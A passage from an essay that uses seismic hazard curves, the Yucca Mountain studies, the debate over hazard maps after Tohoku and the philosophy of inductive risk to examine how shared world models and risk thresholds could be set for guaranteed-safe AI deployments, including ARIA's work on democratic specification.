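| Use | Threshold | Return period in years | Shaking in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, Romania's 2013 code | 20% in 50 years | 225 | 0.15 g |
| Buildings, recommended value in the 2004 Eurocode 8 | 10% in 50 years | 475 | 0.23 g |
| Buildings, US model code of 2000 | 2% in 50 years | 2,475 | 0.51 g |
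| The most dangerous dams, international guidelines | 1 in 10,000 a year | 10,000 | 0.81 g |
| New nuclear plants, US guidance (rarer of two levels used) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100,000 | 1.4 g |

Eurocode 8, the European standard for earthquake-resistant buildings, leaves this choice to each country, while the design rules around it are common to all. This closely resembles a shared world model with local thresholds. Changing the threshold means reading the hazard curve at a different point and requires no new seismology. The engineering may change a great deal, however, since the nuclear plant in this town has to withstand six times the acceleration that the recommended Eurocode threshold implies.

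### From a limit on shaking to a limit on collapse

US engineers later changed the harm predicate as well. Two cities can have the same 2,475-year shaking but different risks of collapse, because the risk also depends on the rest of the hazard curve. Suppose buildings in both cities can withstand at most 1.5 times the 2,475-year shaking. If stronger shaking comes once in 10,000 years in one city and once in 5,000 years in the other, the probability of collapse over 50 years is about 0.5% in the first and 1% in the second.

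In 2010, the American Society of Civil Engineers therefore adopted a target of a 1% probability of collapse in 50 years for ordinary buildings. To apply it, engineers combine the hazard curve with a fragility curve, which gives the probability that a building collapses at each level of shaking. The standard assumes a building that follows the code has a 10% chance of collapsing at the mapped level. The standard caps the design shaking close to some very active faults, so the risk there can exceed the target.

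In the grid example, the hospital's operator needed a new physical model to count voltage dips as harm. The US engineers could keep their hazard curves and add a fragility curve, because an earthquake damages an ordinary building mainly through the shaking at its base, which the hazard model already included. The fragility curve's 10% figure is a convention for a whole class of buildings, and it is hard to test because few modern buildings have collapsed under measured shaking.

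### The US national model

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has developed its national hazard model over five decades. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version. One component forecasts the location, size and frequency of earthquakes. It draws on a catalogue of 66,272 earthquakes since 1568 in the 48 contiguous states, and on about 1,000 fault sections in the West, some 350 more than in the previous version. The other component predicts the shaking from each earthquake. The code and data are public.

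Experts disagree about many parts of such a model, and the USGS represents their disagreement with a logic tree. Each branch is one combination of plausible choices and has a weight. For example, the USGS team used three methods of separating main earthquakes from aftershocks and gave them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the contiguous states. The team gives competing models equal weights unless one fits the data better or has another clear advantage. More than 50 reviewers examined the components, and scientists and users commented at over 25 public workshops. Some reviewers objected that certain models had arrived late or without enough documentation. In those cases the team followed the consensus of the review panels, which was not always unanimous.

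Most users then work with the weighted average of the branches, which a minority view can dominate. Suppose experts give a weight of 90% to a model in which some level of shaking occurs once in 10,000 years, and 10% to one in which it occurs once in 500. The average rate is

$$\frac{0.9}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.1}{500}=0.00029,$$

or about once in 3,400 years, and the minority model accounts for more than two thirds of it. A building authority with a 2,475-year threshold would consider this level rare enough. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' treatment of Knightian uncertainty, the two models would have no weights, so the verifier would have to use once in 500 years and the authority would have to design for stronger shaking. Seismologists can publish usable numbers partly because they are willing to put probabilities on their own disagreements. A certificate that relied on such weights would be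 only as good as the panel that chose them.

Engineers still have to supply some facts about each site and building. Soft soil can amplify shaking, so an engineer measures or estimates how fast shear waves travel through the top 30 metres of ground. The USGS publishes results for eight site classes, and in some regions it also accounts for deep basins of sediment. The engineer also needs the building's natural period of vibration, because a tall building responds to slower shaking than a house does. The model covers 21 periods. These additions are small compared with the national catalogue of faults, which no single builder could afford to compile.

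The model also has a validity condition that the earlier cases lacked, a range of thresholds for which its results are best defined. Petersen and colleagues put that range at return periods of about 475 to 10,000 years. At shorter return periods, aftershocks become important, but the standard method omits them because they do not occur independently. At longer ones, the evidence about prehistoric earthquakes is too thin without extensive studies of individual faults, like those done for nuclear plants and important dams. Users with the strictest thresholds can therefore reuse the method and much of the data, but they cannot simply read values from the national curve at longer return periods.

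### OpenQuake as a common language

Countries without a large geological survey can draw on the Global Earthquake Model Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Pavia, Italy. It maintains OpenQuake, open-source software that calculates hazard curves and earthquake damage. The foundation has also collected national and regional models from around the world, converted them to OpenQuake's format, and added its own models for areas that had none.

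This arrangement resembles ARIA's plan on a smaller scale. The teams share a format and a program, but each keeps its own description of the local faults. A researcher can run the Italian and Japanese models with the same software and trace why they differ. However, neighbouring teams can make different choices about the same fault, so their estimates may not match at the border. The foundation blends the results near borders to produce a smooth global map, which is easier to use but doesn't settle which team was right.

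### What happens at the far end of the curve

Changing only the spread in the ground-motion equation for the invented town shows why the range of thresholds matters. Two thirds of earthquakes now cause between 0.5 and 2 times the typical shaking, instead of between 0.55 and 1.8 times. Twenty recordings would hardly be enough to tell the two spreads apart.

| Yearly rate | Original spread | Wider spread | Increase |
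|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 475 | 0.23 g | 0.26 g | 12% |
| 1 in 2,475 | 0.51 g | 0.57 g | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.81 g | 0.96 g | 19% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2 g | 3.0 g | 39% |
| 1 in 100 million | 4.2 g | 6.6 g | 56% |

The uncertainty means using some extra steel in an ordinary building, but it changes the answer by more than half for a facility with a threshold of 1 in 100 million. The shaking on the curve also keeps increasing as the rate falls, because the usual bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of shaking has no upper limit.

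The US Department of Energy faced this problem at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the designated site for storing highly radioactive waste underground. *Probabilistic seismic hazard analyses for ground motions and fault displacement at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Stepp et al., 2001) describes the original study. Six teams of three experts assessed the earthquake sources, and seven individual experts assessed the ground motion. The study calculated the shaking for the design levels, which were yearly probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

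The regulations for the store went much further. According to King, Coppersmith and Quittmeyer (2004), in *Bounding Peak Ground Velocities for Seismic Events at Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, the project had to consider ground motions with yearly probabilities as low as $10^{-8}$. This is equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance over 10,000 years. Analysts therefore extended the 1998 hazard curve. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, give the results for a hypothetical outcrop of the rock at the depth of the store:

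| Yearly probability | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| $10^{-7}$ | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| $10^{-8}$ | 11 g | 13 m/s |

Nobody has recorded an earthquake that moved the ground at 13 m/s (about 47 km/h), and most qualified seismologists think it is physically impossible. The arithmetic was correct, but the experts had put no upper limit on their ground-motion distributions, so the calculated speed rises without limit as the probability falls.

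The main faults near the mountain produce a large earthquake every 50,000 to 100,000 years. Shaking with a yearly probability of $10^{-6}$ is therefore only the strongest in 10 or 20 such earthquakes, which is close to what recordings from elsewhere can support. At $10^{-8}$, it is the strongest in 1,000 or 2,000, and no comparable set of recordings exists.

### Evidence from balanced rocks

The Department of Energy then funded a five-year, $5 million research programme to find out what shaking was plausible. Hanks and colleagues describe two kinds of evidence that do not depend on the old curve.

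One is the strength of rock, since very strong shaking would break the rock it travels through and use up its energy doing so. Calculations by D. J. Andrews and colleagues put the limit at Yucca Mountain at 3.6 m/s if the rock can deform permanently and 5.8 m/s if it cannot. The second figure is less than half the curve's value at $10^{-8}$.

The other kind of evidence comes from things that strong shaking would have destroyed. The rock at the depth of the store contains cavities that formed as it cooled about 12 million years ago. They show no damage, so the researchers consider it unlikely that the ground there has ever moved faster than 1 or 2 m/s. On the mountain's west face, boulders have stood in precarious positions for tens of thousands of years.

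Researchers can use balanced rocks to test a hazard curve. If the curve implies that shaking strong enough to topple a rock occurs at a yearly rate $\lambda$, the probability that the rock survives $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. For a rock that has stood for 70,000 years, a rate of once in 5,000 years would give a survival probability of less than one in a million, so its survival would be strong evidence against the curve. For one rock at Yucca Mountain, nicknamed Matt Cubed, the researchers had to divide the rates in the 1998 curve by between 21 and 30 to give it a 5% chance of surviving. The result depends on how long the rock has been precarious, which is hard to determine. If it has been precarious for only 15,000 years, the shortest time they considered possible, the conflict with the curve mostly disappears.

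Hanks and colleagues conclude that the 1998 curve greatly overstated the hazard, even at yearly probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Later ground-motion equations gave lower typical shaking, and some of the original experts had assumed very wide spreads, which matter more as the probability falls. They reject the easy fix of cutting off every distribution at two or three standard deviations, because they know of no analysis that would justify it. By 2013, the store's future looked bleak, and nobody had planned a new hazard study.

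An overestimate of this kind keeps a safety proof sound, as an over-approximation does, but engineers may have to design for motions that cannot happen. The error was an overestimate only by luck, because the experts had not set out to bound the shaking from above. Elsewhere, a curve with the same kind of gap has turned out far too low. Hanks (2002), in *Geologic Repositories, Earth Sciences at the Limits, and Beyond*, had already observed that the earth sciences will always be limited in the questions they can answer, especially when the tolerated probability is very small. A shared model that is adequate for one user's threshold can therefore be inadequate for another's, even if both users count the same events as harm.

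### The dispute after Tohoku

In March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan's Tohoku coast sent a tsunami over 10-metre sea walls. More than 19,000 people died or went missing. The earthquake strongly shook parts of the region where Japan's official 2010 hazard map had put the probability of strong shaking within 30 years below 0.1%, which corresponds to a return period of over 30,000 years.

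*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) traces the error to assumptions that supported each other. The mapmakers had divided the offshore fault into segments and assumed the segments would not break together. The written record contained no magnitude 9 earthquake there, and a popular theory held that such earthquakes needed young, fast-moving plates. In 2011, five segments broke at once. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had already undermined the theory, and geologists had found deposits from a huge tsunami in 869, but the mapmakers had not yet taken either into account.

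Stein and colleagues describe similar failures elsewhere. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which killed more than 80,000 people, occurred on a fault that a map had rated as low hazard because instruments had recorded few earthquakes there. In Christchurch, New Zealand, the shaking in 2011 was much stronger than the area's map had predicted for the next 10,000 years. They attribute such failures to bad physics, bad assumptions, bad data or bad luck, and argue that there had been too many to blame on luck alone. They ask mapmakers to publish their uncertainties and to test maps against simple alternatives, such as one that gives a whole region the same hazard.

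A logic tree would have helped the Japanese mapmakers only if one of its branches had allowed the segments to break together. This omission resembles the missing caches in the processor models, but here seismologists could add the missing behaviour without changing their method. The 2023 US model includes earthquakes that spread across several faults.

Defenders of the method answered that a probabilistic map allows for some places to shake harder than the mapped level. If a map gives the 475-year shaking for 1,000 widely separated places, about two of them should exceed it every year, and those are the places that make the news. Arthur Frankel of the USGS argued along these lines in his *Comment on "Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it"* (2013). In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?* (2012), Hanks,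 Beroza and Toda replied to an earlier opinion piece by the same three critics and accused them of confusing where earthquakes occur with how often shaking exceeds a given level, which also depends on distance and on the spread in ground motion.

The defenders are right that a few disasters cannot refute a map, and Stein and colleagues concede that looking only at large earthquakes biases the comparison. But people could defend a bad map the same way. To tell good maps from bad ones, researchers have to count every site, including the many where nothing happened.

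### What the tests can and cannot show

Mak and Schorlemmer (2016), in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps*, tested four versions of the US map against shaking observed since 2000, so most of the data had not been used to make the maps. In California they used data from 690 recording stations. In the central and eastern states, which have few instruments, they used reports the public had submitted online. The forecasts of peak acceleration were generally consistent with the observations in both regions. In California, the forecasts of slower shaking, the kind that affects taller buildings, were somewhat too high.

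A test at a single site has little chance of exposing a wrong forecast, so the two researchers pooled the stations in each region. Even so, the pooled records mostly test the more frequent levels of shaking. The Californian stations had operated for just under ten years each on average, or about 6,700 station-years in total. One would expect about 14 stations to exceed their 475-year level of shaking in that time, fewer than three to exceed their 2,475-year level, and probably none to exceed their 10,000-year level. Because one earthquake shakes many stations, the records are not independent, which weakens the evidence further. The test therefore supports using the map for ordinary buildings but provides almost no evidence about the levels that matter for a nuclear plant.

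Hazard maps can also be compared with historical records, which reach further back. Salditch and Stein (2021), in *Do PSHA maps overpredict or are there shaking deficits in the historic record?*, reported that the maps predicted stronger shaking than the records showed for California, Italy, Japan and Nepal. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, found that much of this apparent overprediction came from how the maps and records were compared. The maps forecast acceleration or velocity, whereas old records describe effects such as fallen chimneys, and the equations for converting one into the other were misleading.

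Stein, who led the 2012 critique, now sees "no fundamental problem" with the maps, according to Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred* (2024). He still expects some maps to be too high and others too low where the earthquake history is short or poorly understood. His former co-author Robert Geller had become more critical. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, argue that objective testing has never validated the method and that its assumptions conflict with earthquake physics. The American tests suggest this criticism is too broad for moderate thresholds, but it is hard to contradict for very strict ones because hardly any records could provide a test.

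### What a model for AI deployments would lack

A fault slips at the same rate whether the town above it has wooden houses or a nuclear plant, so one hazard curve works for every design. An AI controller on a grid or a road, by contrast, affects the people and machines around it, and they may adapt to it or try to exploit it. The rate of dangerous situations can therefore change with each new controller, which was also the Mobileye researchers' objection to simulators.

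Seismologists have faced a mild version of this problem. Companies in Oklahoma and neighbouring states caused thousands of earthquakes by injecting waste water underground, some strong enough to do damage. Petersen and colleagues leave such earthquakes out of the long-term model because they are generally temporary and their rate can change quickly when companies or regulators act. The USGS covered them in separate one-year forecasts, the last in 2018. A model of people who interact with an AI system would have to treat hazards that change with human decisions as the normal case.

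Engineers of dams, schools and bridges also benefit from sharing a starting quantity, the shaking at the site, even though these structures fail in different ways. Blackouts, spoiled vaccines and leaked passwords have no such quantity in common. A single field may have something close to one, such as the voltage where a grid meets its customers, and a shared model would be most useful where people can agree on such a quantity.

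The evidence for rare earthquakes is also older than the systems that depend on it. Geologists can dig trenches across a fault to find evidence of earthquakes from thousands of years ago, and at Yucca Mountain they could check a hazard curve against rocks that had stood since the last ice age. Records of how people behave around a new AI system start only when someone deploys it. An operator who wants a threshold of one in ten thousand a year would have to rely almost entirely on the model's structure for assurance, in an environment that may change faster than the records accumulate.

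## Separating the science from the choice of acceptable risk

Seismologists can finish a hazard curve before anyone decides how safe a building has to be. US regulators wanted a similar division for toxic chemicals, where the science was much less settled. Around 1980, manufacturers and campaigners disputed whether federal agencies had acted on evidence or politics when they restricted substances such as saccharin. Some critics wanted to move the scientific work to a separate central body. Congress asked for advice, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report, known in the field as the Red Book, is still the usual reference for the division.

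### The 1983 report and its default assumptions

The committee defined risk assessment as using the available facts to describe what exposure to a hazard does to people's health. Risk management is choosing what to do about the risk, a choice that also depends on costs, engineering and politics. An assessment has four steps: establishing whether a substance causes harm, establishing how the harm depends on the dose, estimating how much of the substance people take in, and combining the answers into an estimate of risk.

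The committee wanted the public to be able to see whether an agency had restricted a substance because it was dangerous or because restricting it was cheap. It also wanted to stop officials who had already chosen a policy from shaping the risk estimate to support it. But it advised against a separate institution for risk assessment, because assessors need to talk to the people who will use their results.

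The committee also did not claim that assessment was free of policy. Suppose 10 of 50 rats develop tumours at a daily dose of 100 mg per kilogram of body weight, no unexposed rats do, and people take in 0.001 mg per kilogram a day. The estimated risk to people depends almost entirely on what the assessor assumes about doses that nobody has tested.

| Assumption about low doses | Estimated lifetime risk |
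|---|---|
| Risk is proportional to the dose | 2 in a million |
| Risk is proportional to the square of the dose | 2 in 100 billion |
| Doses below some threshold, higher than people's intake, are harmless | 0 |

An experiment to distinguish the first row from the last would take millions of rats. The committee found many such gaps, and called the policy for filling them "risk assessment policy" to distinguish it from risk management. It recommended that agencies write guidelines that apply to every substance, with a default assumption for each gap, and depart from a default when there is scientific evidence against it. An agency could still choose cautious defaults, but would have to choose them before knowing which company's product they would affect.

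Over-approximation in a world model is a default of this kind, since it also fills a gap in knowledge with a cautious assumption.

### How later reports changed the division

The National Research Council returned to the subject in *Understanding Risk* (1996). By then the main complaint was that a technically sound assessment could fail to address the concerns of the people affected. For example, officials might commission a study of an incinerator's cancer risk when people living nearby were worried about the fish they caught downstream. The committee recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. The people affected would help decide which harms to study, and the results would inform the next round of discussion.

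A later committee examined risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that the available data often did not match the information officials needed, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008). The committee's report, the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), kept the four steps of 1983 but placed them inside a broader decision-making process. According to the report's introduction, risk managers consult the assessors and other interested parties about the goals, the options and how complex the assessment needs to be before the assessors plan their work.

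The 2009 committee also asked the EPA to state how much evidence would justify departing from a default, and it pointed out that some defaults were missing. Regulators often treated untested chemicals as if they posed no risk, an assumption nobody had ever defended. When modellers leave a variable out of a world model, they likewise treat it as if it posed no risk.

Under the revised scheme, risk managers help choose the questions but still have no say in the answers. Applying this to a shared world model means involving future operators and the people they serve before the modelling starts. That is harder than it was for the EPA, because many of the model's eventual operators don't exist yet.

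### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers have a more general argument that scientists cannot leave all the value judgements to others. Richard Rudner gave the classic version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
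4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

The fourth premise is easy to put into numbers. If a hypothesis is true with probability $p$, wrongly accepting it costs $A$ and wrongly rejecting it costs $R$, then accepting it has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)A<pR,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{A}{A+R}.$$

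Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. If wrongly accepting the buckles is as bad as wrongly rejecting them, a probability just over 50% is enough to accept them. If wrongly approving the drug is 9,999 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the probability that it is safe has to exceed 99.99%.

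Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). In his view, scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever has to act. He gave the example of a vaccine that may contain live polio virus. A doctor treating children should demand a higher probability that the vaccine is safe than a vet treating animals, so no single standard of acceptance would be right for both. The scientist who tested the batch may not know which of them will use it.

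Sharing a world model between deployments relies on Jeffrey's division of labour, in which the verifier reports a bound and each operator applies its own threshold. His point about unknown uses matters more when a model has many users, because its builders can't set a level of caution that suits every user.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, so the problem returns. Jeffrey answered that people can have a degree of belief without accepting a further hypothesis about it. His answer is convincing for a belief that somebody merely holds, but somebody has to decide when a figure is ready to publish, and an operator who relies on the figure will want to know how they decided.

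### Douglas, Steele and Betz

Heather Douglas shifted attention to choices that scientists make before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses an experiment in which rats were fed dioxin. Different pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and they disagreed about how many rats had tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancerous overstates the danger if they are benign, and counting them as benign understates it if they are cancerous. The count goes into the dose-response curve, and an official who reads the final probability cannot see how the pathologist classified the borderline slides.

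A defender of Jeffrey could ask pathologists to report a probability for each slide and have a computer carry those probabilities through to the final estimate. This would work for slides, but it would be much harder to do for every choice in a large study, including which strain of rat to use and when to stop.

In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele argues that even scientists with well-founded beliefs must make value judgments when they translate those beliefs into the format policymakers use. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. A scientist whose evidence supports a probability somewhere between 85% and 93% must choose between "very likely", which may overstate the evidence, and "likely", which may understate it. Which mistake is worse depends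 on what people will do with the report.

Gregor Betz defends the separation in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argues that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. They can then accept it without weighing the consequences of error, just as they accept that the Earth is round. In Steele's case, "likely" is such a hedge because it is correct for every probability from 85% to 93%.

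Betz shows that, by hedging, scientists can report uncertain findings without first deciding which mistake would be worse. But hedging loses information. A policymaker who would act only if the probability exceeded 90% can't tell from "likely" whether to act. The scientist could report the full range instead, which is close to what guaranteed-safe AI proposes.

### Do sets of probabilities solve the problem?

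A world model that returns a set of probability distributions is a hedge in Betz's sense. If the evidence supports only a probability between 1% and 10% for a cold winter, the modeller can put that range into the model without reducing it to a single number.

Somebody still has to decide where the set ends. With invented figures for a grid, the modeller might consider three ranges of winter weather:

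| Winters that the model allows | Proved limit on the yearly risk of a blackout |
|---|---|
| As cold as any since 2000 | $4\times10^{-5}$ |
| As cold as any since 1950 | $9\times10^{-5}$ |
| Up to 3°C colder than any on record | $3\times10^{-4}$ |

An operator with a threshold of $10^{-4}$ can deploy on either of the first two rows but not on the third. A modeller who publishes only one row in effect makes the decision for every operator. Publishing all three lets the operators decide, as publishing the measured frequencies would for a braking limit. Publishing the alternatives also works for many of the choices Douglas has in mind, provided the modellers know they are making a choice and have the resources to run the alternatives.

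The rule for using the set also involves a value judgement. Suppose the existing control scheme has a yearly risk between $1.4\times10^{-4}$ and $1.6\times10^{-4}$, while a new, less well understood AI controller has a risk between $0.1\times10^{-4}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$. Someone who compares the worst cases will keep the existing scheme, while someone who compares the midpoints will switch to the AI controller. They have the same evidence but disagree about how to act on the uncertainty that remains. A verifier that reports only whether the upper limit is below the threshold applies the worst-case rule for everyone who relies on it. Reporting both ends of the range would at least let an operator see that the decision depends on this judgement.

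Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a distribution over world models instead of a set. This avoids the worst-case rule, but someone then has to give each model a weight, as expert panels do for earthquake hazard.

Reporting sets therefore rescues much of Jeffrey's position, but only for uncertainties the modellers have recognised. A possibility they never thought of will be missing from every row of the table.

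### Value judgements inside a shared model

A harm predicate can refer only to what the model contains, so the choice of variables also determines whose harm an operator can take into account. If a shared grid model stops at the substations, no operator can certify that a controller is safe for patients on home ventilators without extending the model, even if the modellers left out households only to save time.

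Cautious assumptions are easier to share than they were under the 1983 approach. A single cautious value usually guards against only one kind of harm. For example, assuming high demand tends to overstate the risk of overloaded lines but understates the risk of excessive voltage, which tends to occur when demand is low and solar output is high. A range that includes both high and low demand guards against both, because adding possibilities can never lower the worst case. Operators with different harm predicates can therefore safely use the same over-approximation.

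Operators won't all find a model with a wide range equally useful. The range may stop a good controller from passing, and the harm this does depends on what the operator uses in the meantime. An operator whose existing scheme works well loses a little money, but if the scheme causes a blackout every winter, excessive caution in the model prolongs the blackouts. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for over-approximation only "if feasible", and whoever decides what is feasible also decides how to balance these harms.

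Modellers also have to decide when to stop improving the model. Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020) that a model should be judged by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than by whether it is true or closely resembles its target in general. Adequacy also depends on who uses the model, with what methods and in what circumstances. For example, grid engineers often use DC power flow, a simplified set of equations that assumes every voltage is at its normal level. It gives good estimates of how heavily each line is loaded, but it can't predict voltage problems because it assumes there are none.

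On Parker's view, nobody can certify a shared model as good enough in general. Its maintainers can instead publish a list of the purposes they have tested it for, with the evidence for each. The description of each purpose should include the risk threshold, because a hazard curve adequate for an ordinary building may be inadequate for a nuclear waste store. The model can still be shared, as long as operators don't treat the list as a general endorsement.

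Values can also enter a model through the order in which people build it. In *Values and Evidence* (2018), Parker and Eric Winsberg argue that modellers' priorities affect the probabilities they later report, even if they never let a preference influence how they read the evidence. If city operators pay for the first ten years of work on a grid model, it will probably describe cities in detail and rural lines roughly. A rural operator who adopts it will get wider uncertainty ranges and find it harder to certify a controller. No equation in the model favours cities, so an auditor checking the equations for value judgements would find none. Involving rural operators in the planning, as the 2009 committee recommended, would help only if someone also paid for the extra work.

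### Who may set the threshold

An operator that sets its own risk threshold earns money from the deployment, while other people bear much of the risk. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a guaranteed-safe AI system instead requires a specification that encodes "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

It is not obvious whether criteria for acceptable risk should limit individual risk, societal risk or both. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that Chauncey Starr, an engineer who studied which risks societies accept, distinguished the two and found that they often conflict. In engineering today, individual risk usually means the chance that a particular person comes to harm, and societal risk concerns how often an accident harms many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people each face a yearly risk of death of 1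 in 100,000. If the deaths are unrelated, one person dies every 100 years on average. If the risk comes from a single plant whose explosion would kill all of them, an explosion happens once every 100,000 years on average. The individual risk and the average number of deaths are the same either way, but most people would not consider the two cases equivalent.

Regulators set limits on large accidents with F-N curves, which give the highest tolerable frequency $F$ of accidents that kill at least $N$ people. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants, for example, allows an accident with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and one with 100 or more deaths once in 10 million years, so accidents ten times as large have to be a hundred times as rare. In an October 2024 call for proposals on the social side of ARIA's programme, Dalrymple asked for ways to elicit such curves from the public and adapt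 them to high-stakes AI.

An F-N curve requires a specification with a series of harm predicates, each with its own threshold, rather than a single pair. For example, "at least 10 deaths" would have one threshold and "at least 100 deaths" another. Whoever chooses a threshold therefore has to choose it together with the harm predicate, and the world model has to predict how many people an accident would kill as well as whether it happens.

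### Results from ARIA's projects

ARIA offered £3.4m for this work over up to 18 months and chose six teams. One team's project is on AI systems that follow the law, and another's is on governing the organisations that build advanced AI. Two of the projects deal directly with how to set specifications.

Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads ARIA's project on deliberation. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) had argued that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions about AI that affect society as a whole, and pointed to early steps such as Meta's Community Forums. For ARIA, the foundation designs and coordinates deliberations meant to produce formal safety specifications. The foundation's website describes this aim but gives no results.

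The other project studies how to combine people's preferences once they have stated them, and has published a theory with experiments. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options society should consent to when people disagree. Each person scores the options and says which are acceptable. A rule then returns the options that have society's consent, which may be anywhere from none to all of them.

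The simplest rule is to consent to every option that at least half of the people accept. A small group that would suffer badly can do nothing about it. Dong and colleagues therefore adapt an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, who proposed giving each group the power to veto a share of the options in proportion to its size. Their preferred rule makes this power depend on how much support an option has. A group $S$ can block an option if all its members find the option unacceptable and

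$$\frac{|S|}{\text{number of people who accept the option}}>1-b,$$

where $b$ is the share of all the options that every member of the group prefers to this one.

In an invented example, 100 residents consider ten packages, each combining a limit on blackout risk with an electricity price. Ninety residents accept the cheapest package, which has the loosest limit. The other ten depend on medical equipment at home. They find this package unacceptable and prefer all nine others, so $b=0.9$. Since $10/90\approx0.11$ is greater than $0.1$, they can block it under the new rule. The package would have passed under the half-of-the-people rule, and under a strictly proportional veto the group would have needed an eleventh member to block it. The new rule also blocks every option that more than half of the people find unacceptable.

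Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets. In one, people had ranked four AI-generated answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. In another, 301 people had said how much various patient features should count in allocating kidneys, and the researchers used these responses to predict their views on 100 hypothetical patients in each of 60 test cases.

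| Rule | Cases in which it consented to an option that a proportional minority veto would block | Cases in which it consented to an option that most people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least half accept | 50 of 319 (AI answers), 37 of 60 (kidneys) | None |
| Proportional veto | None | 52 of 319 (AI answers), 60 of 60 (kidneys) |
| Preferred rule | None | None |

The last row follows from the theorems, so the experiments mainly show how often the simpler rules fail with realistic opinions. None of the data sets contain people's numerical limits on risk. People may find it much harder to say whether one blackout in 10,000 years is acceptable than whether an AI system's answer is acceptable.

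The rule has other limits that matter for setting thresholds. It assumes people report their views honestly, but someone who wants more blocking power could claim to find everything unacceptable. Its result also depends on who writes the list of options. If the operator in the example added ten near-copies of the cheapest package, the ten residents could block only the worst two of the eleven, even if they agreed on the ranking. And because the group has more power than a proportional veto would give it, it sometimes consents to nothing. The grid would then presumably keep its existing control scheme, which also carries a risk that nobody has consented to.

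ARIA's call also asked for bargaining solutions for cases where people's goals cannot be reconciled. John Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over having no agreement. Suppose one threshold gives two towns gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The products are 9 and 16, so Nash's solution is the second threshold, even though the first has the larger total. This method requires a measure of each town's gains, and the towns may dispute that measure as much as the threshold.

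In her 2026 thesis, Ammann keeps the work on preferences and wants specifications that are "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". But even a legitimate threshold is useful only if someone can estimate the risk it limits. Jackson, Raman and Kryś (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that many regulatory proposals require assessments of systemic risks from AI, although rigorous quantitative methods are lacking. Without such methods, a citizens' assembly could agree on a risk limit of one in ten thousand, but nobody could tell whether an AI system meets it.

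### Why local thresholds add up

Suppose every threshold is the result of careful local deliberation. If 10,000 deployments each have a yearly risk of $10^{-4}$ and fail independently, the probability of at least one harmful event in a year is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

Each community has accepted one event in 10,000 years, but across the country that adds up to about one a year. To keep the chance of any event in the country below 1% a year, each deployment would need a limit of about $10^{-6}$ a year, a hundred times stricter. The average stays at one event a year even if failures are not independent. If the deployments share an error in their world model, events happen less often but many happen together, which is worse wherever people have set a strict limit on large accidents.

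Whether the combined risk from many AI systems matters depends on who bears the harm. If a system spoils a batch of vaccine that the manufacturer can replace in time, accepting that risk in 10,000 such systems is a matter of 10,000 separate business decisions. But other people have a legitimate interest in the total risk if each failure could start a spreading fire or a cascading blackout.

Harm also crosses borders. On 4 November 2006, a German grid operator switched off a power line over the river Ems so a cruise ship could pass underneath. Other lines overloaded one after another, the European grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power, many of them in France, Italy and Spain. No risk threshold those countries set for their own operators would have protected them.

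Local thresholds must therefore stay below a ceiling set by everyone who could be harmed. An operator with a hospital on its network may choose a limit stricter than the ceiling, but it cannot choose a looser one just because its own customers agree.

### Dividing a risk budget

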